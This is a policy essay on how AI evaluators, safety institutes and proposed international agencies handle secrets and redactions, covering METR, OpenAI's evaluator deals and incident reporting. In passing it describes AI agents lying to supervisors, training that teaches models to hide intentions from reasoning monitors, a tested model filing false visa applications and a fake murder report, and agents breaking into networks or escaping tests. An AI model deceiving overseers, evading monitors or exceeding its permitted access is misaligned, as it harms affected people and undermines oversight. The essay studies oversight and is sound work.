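At the third level, Anthropic cannot block a report on its risks, incidents or practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can then describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they covered. For example, METR could write that it disagreed with Anthropic's removal of two sentences about training. It is less clear whether METR could add that the sentences made the risk look greater, because that would reveal something about their content.

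The value of this right depends on which categories are on the list. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, says they include customer data, privileged material and architecture, which METR normally can't see anyway. If the list ended there, Anthropic would seldom have anything to redact. But the company also regards details of its computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and METR's work covers training. If the list also included training secrets, Anthropic could remove much more of METR's evidence.

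Anthropic set four conditions for evaluators of frontier models: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access and freedom to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, does not yet have the freedom to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. Independence is a problem with another partner, Faculty, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty belongs to the consultancy Accenture, which NPR pointed out also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses.

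Anthropic compared its system to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but conceded that the parallel is imperfect. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and they can order it to change its behaviour. American bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, which the public can tolerate because the examiners have legal powers. METR has no such powers, so its right to publish matters much more.

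METR assessed Anthropic's redactions before this agreement. METR (2025) reviewed a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, compared the full text with the public version, and found the redactions justified on balance. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the published reasons for them. METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on misalignment (20 October) and on automated research (5 November). As of 23 November, METR's list of publications contained nothing presented as a report by the embedded team, so no public disagreement had yet tested the new terms.

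### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed dismissing three researchers. The Wall Street Journal identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, in work involving an external organisation that evaluates AI models. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reported the allegation that they had shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation.

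The three dismissed researchers responded with an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety, and warned that the dismissals could discourage staff from talking about risks. OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They said an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

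OpenAI declined to discuss the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers were careless, deliberately broke a sensible rule or did something that a safety investigation needed. Some evidence supports the company. Korbak had posted on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so, and he kept his job for weeks afterwards. But the blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and said nobody had a good answer.

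Even if OpenAI was entirely right, the dismissals made other employees' choices harder. Employees who want to help an evaluator need to know what they may share before they speak. Anthropic's staff can share information with METR unless it falls into a closed category, which is a fairly easy rule to follow. OpenAI later did the reverse and approved people in advance.

### OpenAI's November agreements

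OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. It offered access to resources that included source code, training data, monitoring systems and researchers, depending on what each evaluation needed, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms differ considerably:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers.
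- METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts at a task.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's own alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

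In July, METR said that investigators of an incident should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 14 October it proposed that developers allow private interviews and timely publication, and that reports state any redactions and limits on access. It also wanted evaluators to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR was narrower than METR's proposal.

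Apollo's terms are the most informative about secrecy. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

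If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week during training, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. Requiring confirmation is reasonable up to a point, because engineers can be mistaken. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. After the October dismissals, few employees are likely to volunteer information.

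Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also complained that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. This is a fair defence of a pilot, but the evaluators have much less access than Altman promised.

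### When a trade secret is also evidence

A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. Model architecture is a good example. Companies monitor AI agents partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. A design that let a model do more of its reasoning in internal signals and write less of it down would leave monitors with less to read. If it also made the model cheaper to run, it would be a valuable trade secret. Anthropic might share such a detail if METR asked, but METR would have to know to ask about it.

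Simple numbers can cause the same trouble. If evaluators find 12 cases in which an agent lied to its supervisor, the rate is 1.2% over 1,000 work sessions but about one in 830,000 over 10 million. The company may want to hide the number of sessions because it shows rivals how much of its research AI now does, but without that number readers can't tell whether the 12 cases are alarming or trivial. If there were 10 million sessions, the evaluators could leave out both counts and say only that the rate was below one in 100,000. This would tell readers that the lying was rare while giving competitors only a rough minimum for the number of sessions. The evaluators could not add the exact rate and its margin of error, because a rival could use them to estimate the number of sessions.

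Rewording is harder when the secret is the cause of the problem. A training method might reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless, and so teach it to hide its intentions. The evaluators could report that training had encouraged concealment without describing the method, but a skilled rival might guess it from that. In this case the public would benefit if rivals did guess it, because they could avoid the same mistake. The company has a legitimate interest in protecting its method, but that does not justify keeping a safety lesson from everyone else.

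### Who decides what to remove

The company knows best what a competitor could use, but it also has the most to gain from calling an awkward fact confidential. A rule against removing findings for being unfavourable is hard to enforce when those findings rest on confidential evidence. A company may also remove too little, because it has no strong commercial reason to withhold a detail that endangers someone else, such as a flaw that its model found in another firm's software.

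The evaluator knows which facts its conclusions depend on, but it is a poorer judge of commercial value than the company and might publish a harmless-looking detail that helps a rival. It also needs the company's goodwill. METR has disclosed that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of AI products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with the companies, although it says it takes no other payment from them. According to NPR, SecureBio got four business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, instead of the agreed five. The standard SecureBio follows says that at least 20 are often necessary. An evaluator with this little bargaining power might also accept a doubtful redaction.

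An independent panel would have less at stake, but it would know less about the model and the market. Its members would have to read the disputed passages, so more people could leak them. Most qualified experts have worked with the companies or know people who do. A panel could also be slow, which would help a company that wanted to keep a finding unpublished until after a product launch.

For ordinary trade secrets, a panel still seems the best choice, provided it has a deadline and a narrow task. Each side could submit its preferred wording, and the panel would have to pick one of the two, as arbitrators do in American baseball salary disputes. The panel would probably reject an evaluator's full training recipe if the company offered a sensible summary, and reject a company's blank if the evaluator's wording was careful. Since a published secret can't be taken back, the redaction would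 stand until the panel ruled. If the panel missed a 30-day deadline, the evaluator's wording would be published.

That last rule would be reckless for dangerous-capability findings, because a missed deadline could put other people at risk. Even METR's right to challenge a redaction needs care with such findings. A public complaint that a company has hidden something serious about a model's biological skills would tell criminals where to look, while a complaint about a hidden training method would do much less harm.

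### An evaluator that answers to many states

An international AI agency would enter a company under a treaty, so the company could not end its access by letting a contract lapse. That would remove much of the pressure that METR and Redwood described, but governments would apply pressure of their own. When METR calls a redaction unjustified, it is disputing a company's decision, but an agency that said the same of a redaction requested by the host state would be accusing a member government of hiding a risk. Diplomats would press the agency to soften the wording. The host state might also reject experienced inspectors, as Iran did with the IAEA.

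METR can settle on one public version of a report, but the agency's member governments would expect to see more than the public does. Each dispute over a redaction would therefore become a dispute over which governments could read the passage. An outside panel could read everything and tell all members whether the redacted passages affect the conclusion. Governments that distrust the panel would still object, but far fewer people would see the disputed text.

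An international agency would find it difficult to copy Anthropic's information barrier around six METR employees. Its inspectors would answer to a headquarters, and their superiors would want evidence before putting the agency's name to a conclusion. The agency could avoid moving files by sending a second team to check the first team's work on the company's premises, but this would take more people. With six evaluators at each of five developers, the agency would need 30 people before adding any second teams, and a ban on working at two companies would prevent it from sharing evaluators between developers.

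Employees would face the greatest change. A company can let its staff speak freely to an American nonprofit, but it can't permit them to break export law. Under an order like the June directive on Mythos 5, an engineer who explained a restricted model to a foreign inspector could be prosecuted as well as fired. The founding treaty would have to require host states to make such conversations legal on subjects within the agency's mandate, and to stop companies from punishing employees for them.

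## Sharing dangerous findings between national AI safety institutes

Government institutes that test frontier models may want to learn what their counterparts abroad have found before the public does. Ten such bodies launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. They represent Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network is the closest existing arrangement to shared international testing.

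The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) sets out plans for research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. It qualifies all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so members promised to share results only when they see fit. The statement has no rules for handling secrets, such as classification levels or a procedure for responding to leaks.

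In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Two months later, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* said members had yet to settle what evaluators should and should not share. The network's first guidance document, completed around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, covers technical matters such as choosing benchmarks and keeping logs.

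The network represents 35 countries, counting every member state of the European Union. The other 158 members of the United Nations, including China, have no seat.

### Three joint tests

The network has described three joint tests. The pilot in November 2024 used Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had already published. The February 2025 exercise used Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, which also have public weights (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). Members translated prompts into ten languages to see whether the models' safeguards worked equally well in each. France supplied its own cybersecurity test, and British evaluators ran the test's 13,000 prompts ten times each. Sharing that test was probably the closest the members came to exchanging confidential test material.

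In July 2025 the network published a third exercise, on AI agents. The United States does not appear to have contributed. Singapore led tests of whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, and Britain led the cybersecurity tests. The tools in Singapore's tests only simulated actions such as sending money, which avoided unexpected real-world effects (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

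None of the published accounts mentions an unreleased or restricted model. Two models in the third exercise had closed weights, but they were probably ordinary commercial products, since the report cites their developers' general statements that the models were multilingual. Both models in the cybersecurity tests were open-source. The members have therefore practised agreeing on methods without having to protect a dangerous finding.

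The exercises still showed how easily a shared result can mislead. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two cybersecurity models ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. If a model solved 40 of 100 tasks and faults affected 40% of its 60 failures, it might have solved up to 64 without them. The tasks were still solvable by other routes, so the true effect was probably smaller, but a government that received only the 40% success rate would not know that faults might have lowered it. Even a brief report to a foreign institute should include the likely error.

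The third report hid the models' names. It gave the share of tasks that each model handled safely in each language. The better model, "Model A", peaked at about 57% in its best language. If the report had named the models, anyone who wanted to misuse one could have looked up the language in which it was least safe. But readers could still guess Model B's identity. Of the languages tested, it officially supported English, French and Hindi, which matches the published list for Llama 3.1. An agency that anonymised its results would have to check whether harmless-looking details identified the model.

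### A proposal for what to share

Thurnherr wrote the 2025 paper on information sharing from the position of the British and American institutes, which know more than the others because frontier developers operate in their countries. The paper gives three reasons for them to share:

- Common standards would spare companies from conflicting demands and make it harder for them to move to a country with lax rules.
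- Openness would earn the trust of other governments.
- More institutes could then contribute to the research.

If sharing an item would bring some benefit of this kind, Thurnherr asks whether it contains proprietary information and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase national security risks. The institutes can share the item by default if both answers are no, and should withhold it from the network if either is clearly yes. They decide unclear cases one at a time. The table summarises the outcomes.

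| Information | Benefit of sharing | Danger of sharing | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing standards, test software, definitions of an AI incident | Institutes work faster and mean the same thing by the same words | Little | Share by default |
| Early research on safety and testing | Less duplicated work | May also help someone build more capable models | Case by case |
| Risk estimates and forecasts | Governments prepare for the same problems | Could give criminals a reason to break into a model | Case by case |
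| Detailed test methods | More institutes can run the tests | Could help malicious users draw out the same capability | Case by case |
| Results, once a model is on the market | A common picture of what models can do | Developers may object to the detail | Case by case |
| Results before release, access to unreleased models, trade secrets | Other institutes could examine a model early | Developers lose trust; rival states and companies gain | Withhold |
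| Detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies | Others prepare for misuse of a stolen model | Exposes weaknesses that thieves could use | Withhold, or share a less detailed version |

An institute can withhold a finding from the network and still share it with one trusted ally. Britain and the United States signed a memorandum in April 2024 that let their institutes share researchers and information, according to *U.S., U.K. AI Safety Institutes to jointly develop tests* (Hemmadi, 2024). Fewer people can leak what is shared under a bilateral deal, but the deal depends on the two governments staying on good terms, as Britain learned in September 2026 when the White House asked companies to withhold new models from it.

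Thurnherr calls the proposal tentative and admits the categories are broad. The paper also warns that sharing too much could lead every institute to use the same methods and so make the same mistakes.

The proposal suits standards and software well but is weaker on dangerous findings. It focuses on what Britain and the United States would lose from a leak and puts little weight on what other countries would lose from not knowing. It also treats each test result as a single item, although parts of the same result can differ greatly in how dangerous they are and who needs them.

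### One flaw and the people who need to know

AI systems have been finding previously unknown flaws in common software for some time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that an AI agent found and repaired a flaw in the database program SQLite in 2024, and that Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 flaws in open-source software by the summer of 2025. Newer models find many more serious flaws.

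Suppose UK AISI is testing an unreleased American model, and the model finds a flaw in a free file-compression program that runs on most of the world's web servers. The model then writes an attack that takes over a server. The evaluators now know where the flaw is, how to exploit it, how they got the model to find it, and that the model can do this. They could divide this information as follows.

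| Recipient | What it needs | When |
|---|---|---|
| The volunteers who maintain the program | The location of the flaw and an input that triggers it | At once |
| The model's developer | The transcript and the evaluators' method | At once |
| National cyber defence agencies | The program's name and any temporary protection | When there is something they can do |
| Other AI safety institutes | The conclusion, the number of attempts and the likely error | Within days |
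| Everyone who runs the program | The repaired version | As soon as it is ready |
| The public | An account of the flaw and what the model did | After most users have installed the repair |

An input that crashes the program is usually enough to show the maintainers the fault. They do not need the finished attack, which takes further work to turn the crash into control of a server. The developer does need the method, because it has to strengthen the model's safeguards or postpone the release. Other institutes would not need it unless they were about to test the same model.

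Thurnherr's categories would keep the whole finding from the network because it comes from an unreleased model. Withholding the method and the model's name seems right, but the conclusion seems worth sharing, because an institute in Tokyo or Nairobi that knows such models exist can advise its government to prepare for faster repairs. The conclusion alone gives an attacker little, at least now that companies openly advertise models with similar skills.

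The flaw and the method also stay dangerous for different lengths of time. Once the repair is out, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program, but it only threatens users who have not updated. Attackers could still use the method to get the same model to find other flaws. UK AISI would have to keep the method secret until the developer had blocked it, and if the model's weights were public, nobody could ever block it completely.

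This plan assumes that the maintainers can keep up. If the model found 500 flaws and each took a volunteer two days to repair, three volunteers would need about 333 days. Security researchers often publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, which puts pressure on companies that ignore reports. In 90 days these volunteers would have repaired 135 flaws, and a strict deadline would expose the other 365. An institute would have to rank the flaws by severity, release them at a pace the maintainers could handle, and perhaps pay for more maintainers.

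### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI publishes more than Thurnherr's default would suggest. It gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, and names models in its results. Its 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview also gave the number of attempts, which helps readers judge how uncertain the success rate is. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts on the harder cyber range, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

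These scores showed criminals that Mythos was worth stealing, but Anthropic had already indicated that when it restricted the model. The scores did not show how to make it attack a network. UK AISI did roughly the opposite in the joint exercise with its foreign counterparts. The published report gives the settings for the cybersecurity tests, including ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) on each, but calls the models E and F. Neither disclosure includes both the model's name and a detailed method, the combination that would be most useful to an attacker.

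UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls the policy "selective disclosure", which means withholding test questions about weapons or cyberattacks and insights into how to defeat a model's safeguards. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, another member of the network, explains it most fully in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which recommends being as open as possible by default and explaining the purpose, method, model and uncertainty of each test. If the questions are too dangerous to release, evaluators can describe how they wrote and checked them, perhaps with invented examples.

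The Canadian institute distinguishes among the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. It says evaluators could send the details of a successful jailbreak to the developer or to members of the network over a secure channel. Thurnherr is less permissive and would decide case by case. Sharing with members is also riskier than it sounds, because even a well-intentioned member may have insecure computers. The network has published guidance on how to run a test, but a member that receives a jailbreak also needs rules on who may open the file and when to delete it.

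### Incident registries

The OECD already runs a public monitor of AI incidents, which has few secrets to protect because it works from news reports. One entry, *Tech Giants Warn of Surge in AI-Driven Cyberattacks, Urge Global Cyber Defense* (2026), covers an open letter from more than 100 companies and has a summary labelled as AI-written. Such a monitor is useful for spotting trends, but it can't include incidents that companies have kept secret.

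The scientists who called for an international registry in October 2026 wanted to fill that gap. More than 400 people from 34 countries signed their letter, according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. They also proposed that an international body set containment standards and that developers initially keep frontier models on computers with no outside connection. According to Report, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher formerly at Meta, did not sign and has attributed the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. The signatories partly agreed, calling some of the incidents an "irresponsible lapse" in ordinary security. This disagreement matters little for the registry, because engineers can also learn from reports of engineering failures.

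News accounts of the letter mention only one secrecy term, that the registry should "eventually" become public. They mention no deadline, no rule on who could read entries before then and no way to settle disputes over redactions. A registry could limit the damage from a leak by leaving full reports with national authorities and holding only an index with the date, the type of incident and a contact. EU governments have proposed something similar for ordinary cyber incidents, with a reporting point in each country and an information point at ENISA, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

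### The American reporting demand

In early October Anthropic told the US government that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a public State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The model had also sent a false murder report to the Philadelphia police, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

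The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had set up days earlier, responded on 9 October that AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair the harm. It called this a national security obligation but named no penalties, as Aydogan (2026) noted in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. A week later, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. On 17 October, the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's recommendations are due by 1 February 2027.

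The demand therefore has political force but little legal force so far. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an item on the website of the software vendor Emergent, says the task force has since urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report incidents. If that is accurate, it would reward openness, but it could also let a careless company escape a penalty by reporting its own mistakes.

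Most of what is known about the secrecy terms concerns openness. Clayton told Anthropic to be fully transparent with everyone affected and with the public, but Anthropic's report did not name the systems involved. The published statements do not specify which officials may read a company's report, whether they may pass it to other governments, or how long they must protect it.

Other countries have reason to care who receives the reports. Clayton is also the director of national intelligence, and Emil Michael, who is designing the reporting process, is an under secretary in the Department of War. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government data portal this year. Under the new process, American intelligence officials could learn how such a break-in worked before the Australians did. Clayton has said companies must help the organisations affected, which would protect Australia if the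 help came promptly. An international registry could require a company to tell the victim no later than it tells its own government.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

At their September summit, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which contain no confidentiality terms. As an investor pointed out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the statements also do not define an incident or say who would answer on each side. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI but did not put this in writing, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. VOA did not report any terms for the channel.

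The channel would also need information to transmit. In October, Lee and Hedlin pointed out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides the supervision of AI among several agencies.

A useful message could be short. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape a test and enter the network of a Chinese electricity company. The US government would want to convince the Chinese government that this was an accident. It could send the times of the intrusion, the internet addresses the agents used and confirmation that the American company had stopped them. Chinese engineers could check the times and addresses against their own logs, so they would not have to rely entirely on the American account.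 The message would not need to name the model or explain how it escaped.

Even a partial report of the intrusion would reveal that an American model could get into the network, and Beijing might suspect that Washington had chosen which details to send. Matching logs would prove that the intrusion happened as described, but not that it was unintended. To check that, China would probably ask for transcripts, which could contain trade secrets and working attack methods. The two governments might let an outside expert read the transcripts and report only whether anyone had instructed the agents to attack.

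### How widely to share

The main argument for sharing widely is defence. The same programs run in hospitals and power stations everywhere, and a government can't protect them from a flaw it doesn't know about. In an August letter published by OpenAI, more than 100 companies asked for "actionable threat intelligence" to reach defenders around the world and for help for essential services that lack the staff or money to act. Another argument is fairness. People in countries without a frontier developer bear the risks of these models, but they have no say in the tests if their country isn't in the network. In its mission statement, the network promises to include countries in all regions, which is hard to reconcile with sharing results only among ten members.

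The strongest argument for sharing narrowly is that the recipient might exploit the finding. The United States has a standing procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to report a software flaw or keep it for intelligence work. China requires makers of network products to report flaws to a ministry within 48 hours, and outsiders can't see what happens to the reports afterwards. A flaw reported to 35 governments could therefore reach several hacking units without anyone breaking a rule.

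The need to keep companies' trust is a good reason to withhold some findings, but a weak reason to withhold warnings about flaws in other people's software. UK AISI's testing depends on access that developers grant voluntarily, so it would be foolish to send an unreleased model's scores to institutes that the developer had not approved. A flaw in someone else's software, however, is not the developer's trade secret. The developer could reasonably ask an institute to leave the model's name out of the warning, but would have no good reason to object to the warning itself.

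Institutes can avoid much of the conflict between wide and narrow sharing by paying attention to timing. Suppose that before a repair exists, a leak of the flaw would cause £1 billion of damage worldwide, while telling one more government would save that country £2 million, because it could do little beyond disconnecting a few machines. Telling that government makes sense only if it raises the chance of a leak by less than 0.2 percentage points. Once the repair is ready, a leak might cause £50 million of damage, and the government could save £20 million by installing the repair quickly. Telling it would then make sense even if that raised the chance of a leak by nearly 40 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but sharing usually becomes more worthwhile once a repair is ready. If criminals are already using the flaw, secrecy protects little, and the institute should warn everyone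 immediately.

If a model can help make a pathogen, there is no repair to install, and the information stays dangerous for decades. Other governments would have reason to know about the model so they could press the developer to restrict it or watch for suspicious orders of laboratory supplies, but hardly any would need the transcript of its answers.

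## Proposed AI agencies and what their designs say about secrets

The members of the safety institutes' network share only what they choose, and the network can't inspect anyone. Since 2023, scholars and campaigners have designed international bodies with more authority. Much of this work consists of functional typologies, which classify possible AI institutions by the job each would do and mostly leave the problem of secrecy to later negotiators. A few other designs, including a draft treaty, contain rules for handling secrets.

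### Secrecy in the functional typologies

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues described four possible institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). Several of the group worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they knew what companies would want to protect.

A Commission on Frontier AI would assess scientific evidence, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Ho and colleagues mention no secrecy problem for it, which makes sense for a body that reads published papers. But they also note that little research exists on the risks of advanced AI, so the commission might soon want companies' unpublished test results and would then need rules for protecting them.

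An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and perhaps check that states followed them. Ho and colleagues expect some states to fear that inspections would reveal their secrets to adversaries. They think information security rules could solve part of this problem, and that automated monitoring, possibly by AI, might let inspectors examine large training runs without compromising secrets, but they do not explain how. An automated monitor would still have to report some information to someone, and a worried state would want to read its code before accepting it.

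Ho and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Collaborative that would buy or build advanced models and give underserved countries access to them. They recommend restrictions on moving any model weights it holds, and suggest that it may have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. Each exclusion would reduce the risk of theft but make the Collaborative less useful for sharing AI, and they leave open whether anyone can balance the two.

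Ho and colleagues discuss secrecy most fully in their proposal for an AI Safety Project, a joint research centre that would work on models obtained from companies. Its researchers could copy the weights, clone a model by collecting its answers, or learn enough about its architecture and training to build another. Ho and colleagues propose limiting membership, dividing information so that each person sees only part of it, and reviewing work internally. They also propose matching access to the task. Researchers who design evaluations can work through an ordinary interface, while those who study a model's internal workings need the weights but may not need the latest model.

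That last suggestion is sensible for research but less helpful for inspection, because an agency that wants to know whether a new model can design a pathogen has to test that model. A footnote on publication recommends publicising "safety-relevant insights" and letting member states own or license innovations with commercial value. But a method for defeating a model's safeguards is highly relevant to safety and would be dangerous to publicise, so the agency would need another category for it.

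Ho and colleagues also list eight functions that international bodies might perform, such as setting standards and monitoring compliance. Protecting information is not one of them, and the closest is "control inputs", which covers managing models, data and computing power.

Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals and sorted them into seven models, from scientific panels to bodies that enforce bans. Secrecy comes up only in scattered passages:

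- Robert Trager and others proposed an organisation that would certify national regulators. They argued that it would spread fewer industry secrets than international inspection of the companies.
- A critic of centralised control over frontier models, named Howard, warned that it would favour today's leading laboratories and malicious actors willing to steal models.
- Andrea Miotti proposed a Multilateral AGI Consortium that would run the world's only advanced AI facility and share breakthroughs only after proving them safe.
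- Ho and colleagues' plan to divide information appears in the review, as does the concern that a joint research project could leak models.
- Bodies that distribute a technology's benefits tend to attach conditions to access when someone could misuse it.

Trager's certification scheme is the most practical of these ideas. An American company would show its model only to an American regulator, and international staff would check whether the regulator was doing its job, so far fewer foreigners would learn the company's secrets. But other governments would get a certificate instead of evidence, and any dangerous finding would stay with the host state, which might prefer to use it. The certificate would also be only as reliable as the regulator, which is a concern because the American testing centre is so small.

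Miotti's consortium would have no competitors, which would end theft between companies, but it would also put everything worth stealing in one place.

Maas and Villalobos concluded that most proposals were vague and did not develop the specific attributes an institution would need. Proposals in 2023 concentrated on the IAEA, and Maas and Villalobos listed the OPCW among the promising examples that were seldom discussed. This omission was significant because the OPCW has had to protect private companies' secrets for decades.

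*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, recommended an international scientific panel and a twice-yearly policy dialogue among governments. The UN General Assembly has since created versions of both. The advisory body wrote that the UN could offer researchers a "safe harbour" for exchanging ideas about the state of the art. It also wanted governments to use the dialogue to voluntarily share AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded their agencies' capacity.

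The two recommendations set no confidentiality terms. Panel members would be volunteers serving in a personal capacity, and a company engineer among them would still have a non-disclosure agreement with his employer, so he would probably repeat only what was already public. A government that described an attack its agencies could not handle would show every other government what works against it. The dialogue seems better suited to incidents whose causes have already been fixed.

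### A draft treaty with rules on secrets

More explicit rules appear in a draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. The treaty would limit AI training and create an agency, the ISIA, to check that states complied.

*Article X* deals with information from governments, whistleblowers and inspections. An ISIA division would receive what states learned through their own satellites and other surveillance, and would have to take precautions to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. The only precaution the article specifies is a set of secure reporting channels.

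States would also promise not to interfere with one another's surveillance or use deliberate concealment to defeat it. This could conflict with protecting secrets, because AI companies encrypt nearly everything they store or send. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with the SALT II arms treaty of 1979. It let them encrypt missile-test data unless doing so impeded verification, and the United States later accused the Soviet Union of breaking the rule. An AI treaty would have to state that ordinary encryption does not count as concealment.

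The proposed treaty would protect whistleblowers much more strongly than trade secrets. A non-disclosure agreement would have no force against someone who reported, in good faith, a violation of the treaty or a serious risk of human extinction. States would have to shield whistleblowers from dismissal and prosecution and offer them asylum. Exposing a whistleblower's identity without authority would violate the treaty. OpenAI employees had no comparable protection in 2026, when they had to decide what they could tell outside evaluators.

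The weakness is that a whistleblower could report to either ISIA or any member state. An engineer at an American company could give a training method to a rival government, claim to have acted in good faith and expect protection from prosecution. The engineer would have to show that the information was credible and concerned a violation or an extinction risk, but the method might well be part of the evidence. Requiring whistleblowers to report to ISIA first, and letting them turn to a member state if ISIA did not respond by a deadline, would remove most of this risk.

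Article X also provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The inspected state must admit ISIA's team within 24 hours, and both it and the requesting state must approve the inspectors. Each state would face at most 20 such inspections a year. The inspectors must take "absolute care" to protect sensitive information and pass on to ISIA's Executive Council only what is pertinent to the treaty, much as OPCW inspectors must leave out information unrelated to compliance.

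During the 24-hour wait, officials from ISIA or a member state may inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. A rival government's officials could therefore search an engineer's bag, even though the duty of absolute care covers only the inspectors. ISIA could avoid this by doing all the searches itself. The searches would be of limited use anyway, because a company could send its files out over a network.

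The Council must approve each challenge inspection by majority vote. Its members would want evidence, which might expose a spy or a whistleblower to the suspect's allies on the Council. At the OPCW, inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop them (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024), so an accuser can reveal less.

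*Article XIII* covers tests of models that developers have trained legally. ISIA would use the results to decide whether the treaty's limits needed changing. Its officials would run the tests at ISIA's own facilities or at computing clusters it monitors. ISIA could tell member states which tests it ran and give them a summary of the results, but states would get no access to models they did not train unless the owner agreed.

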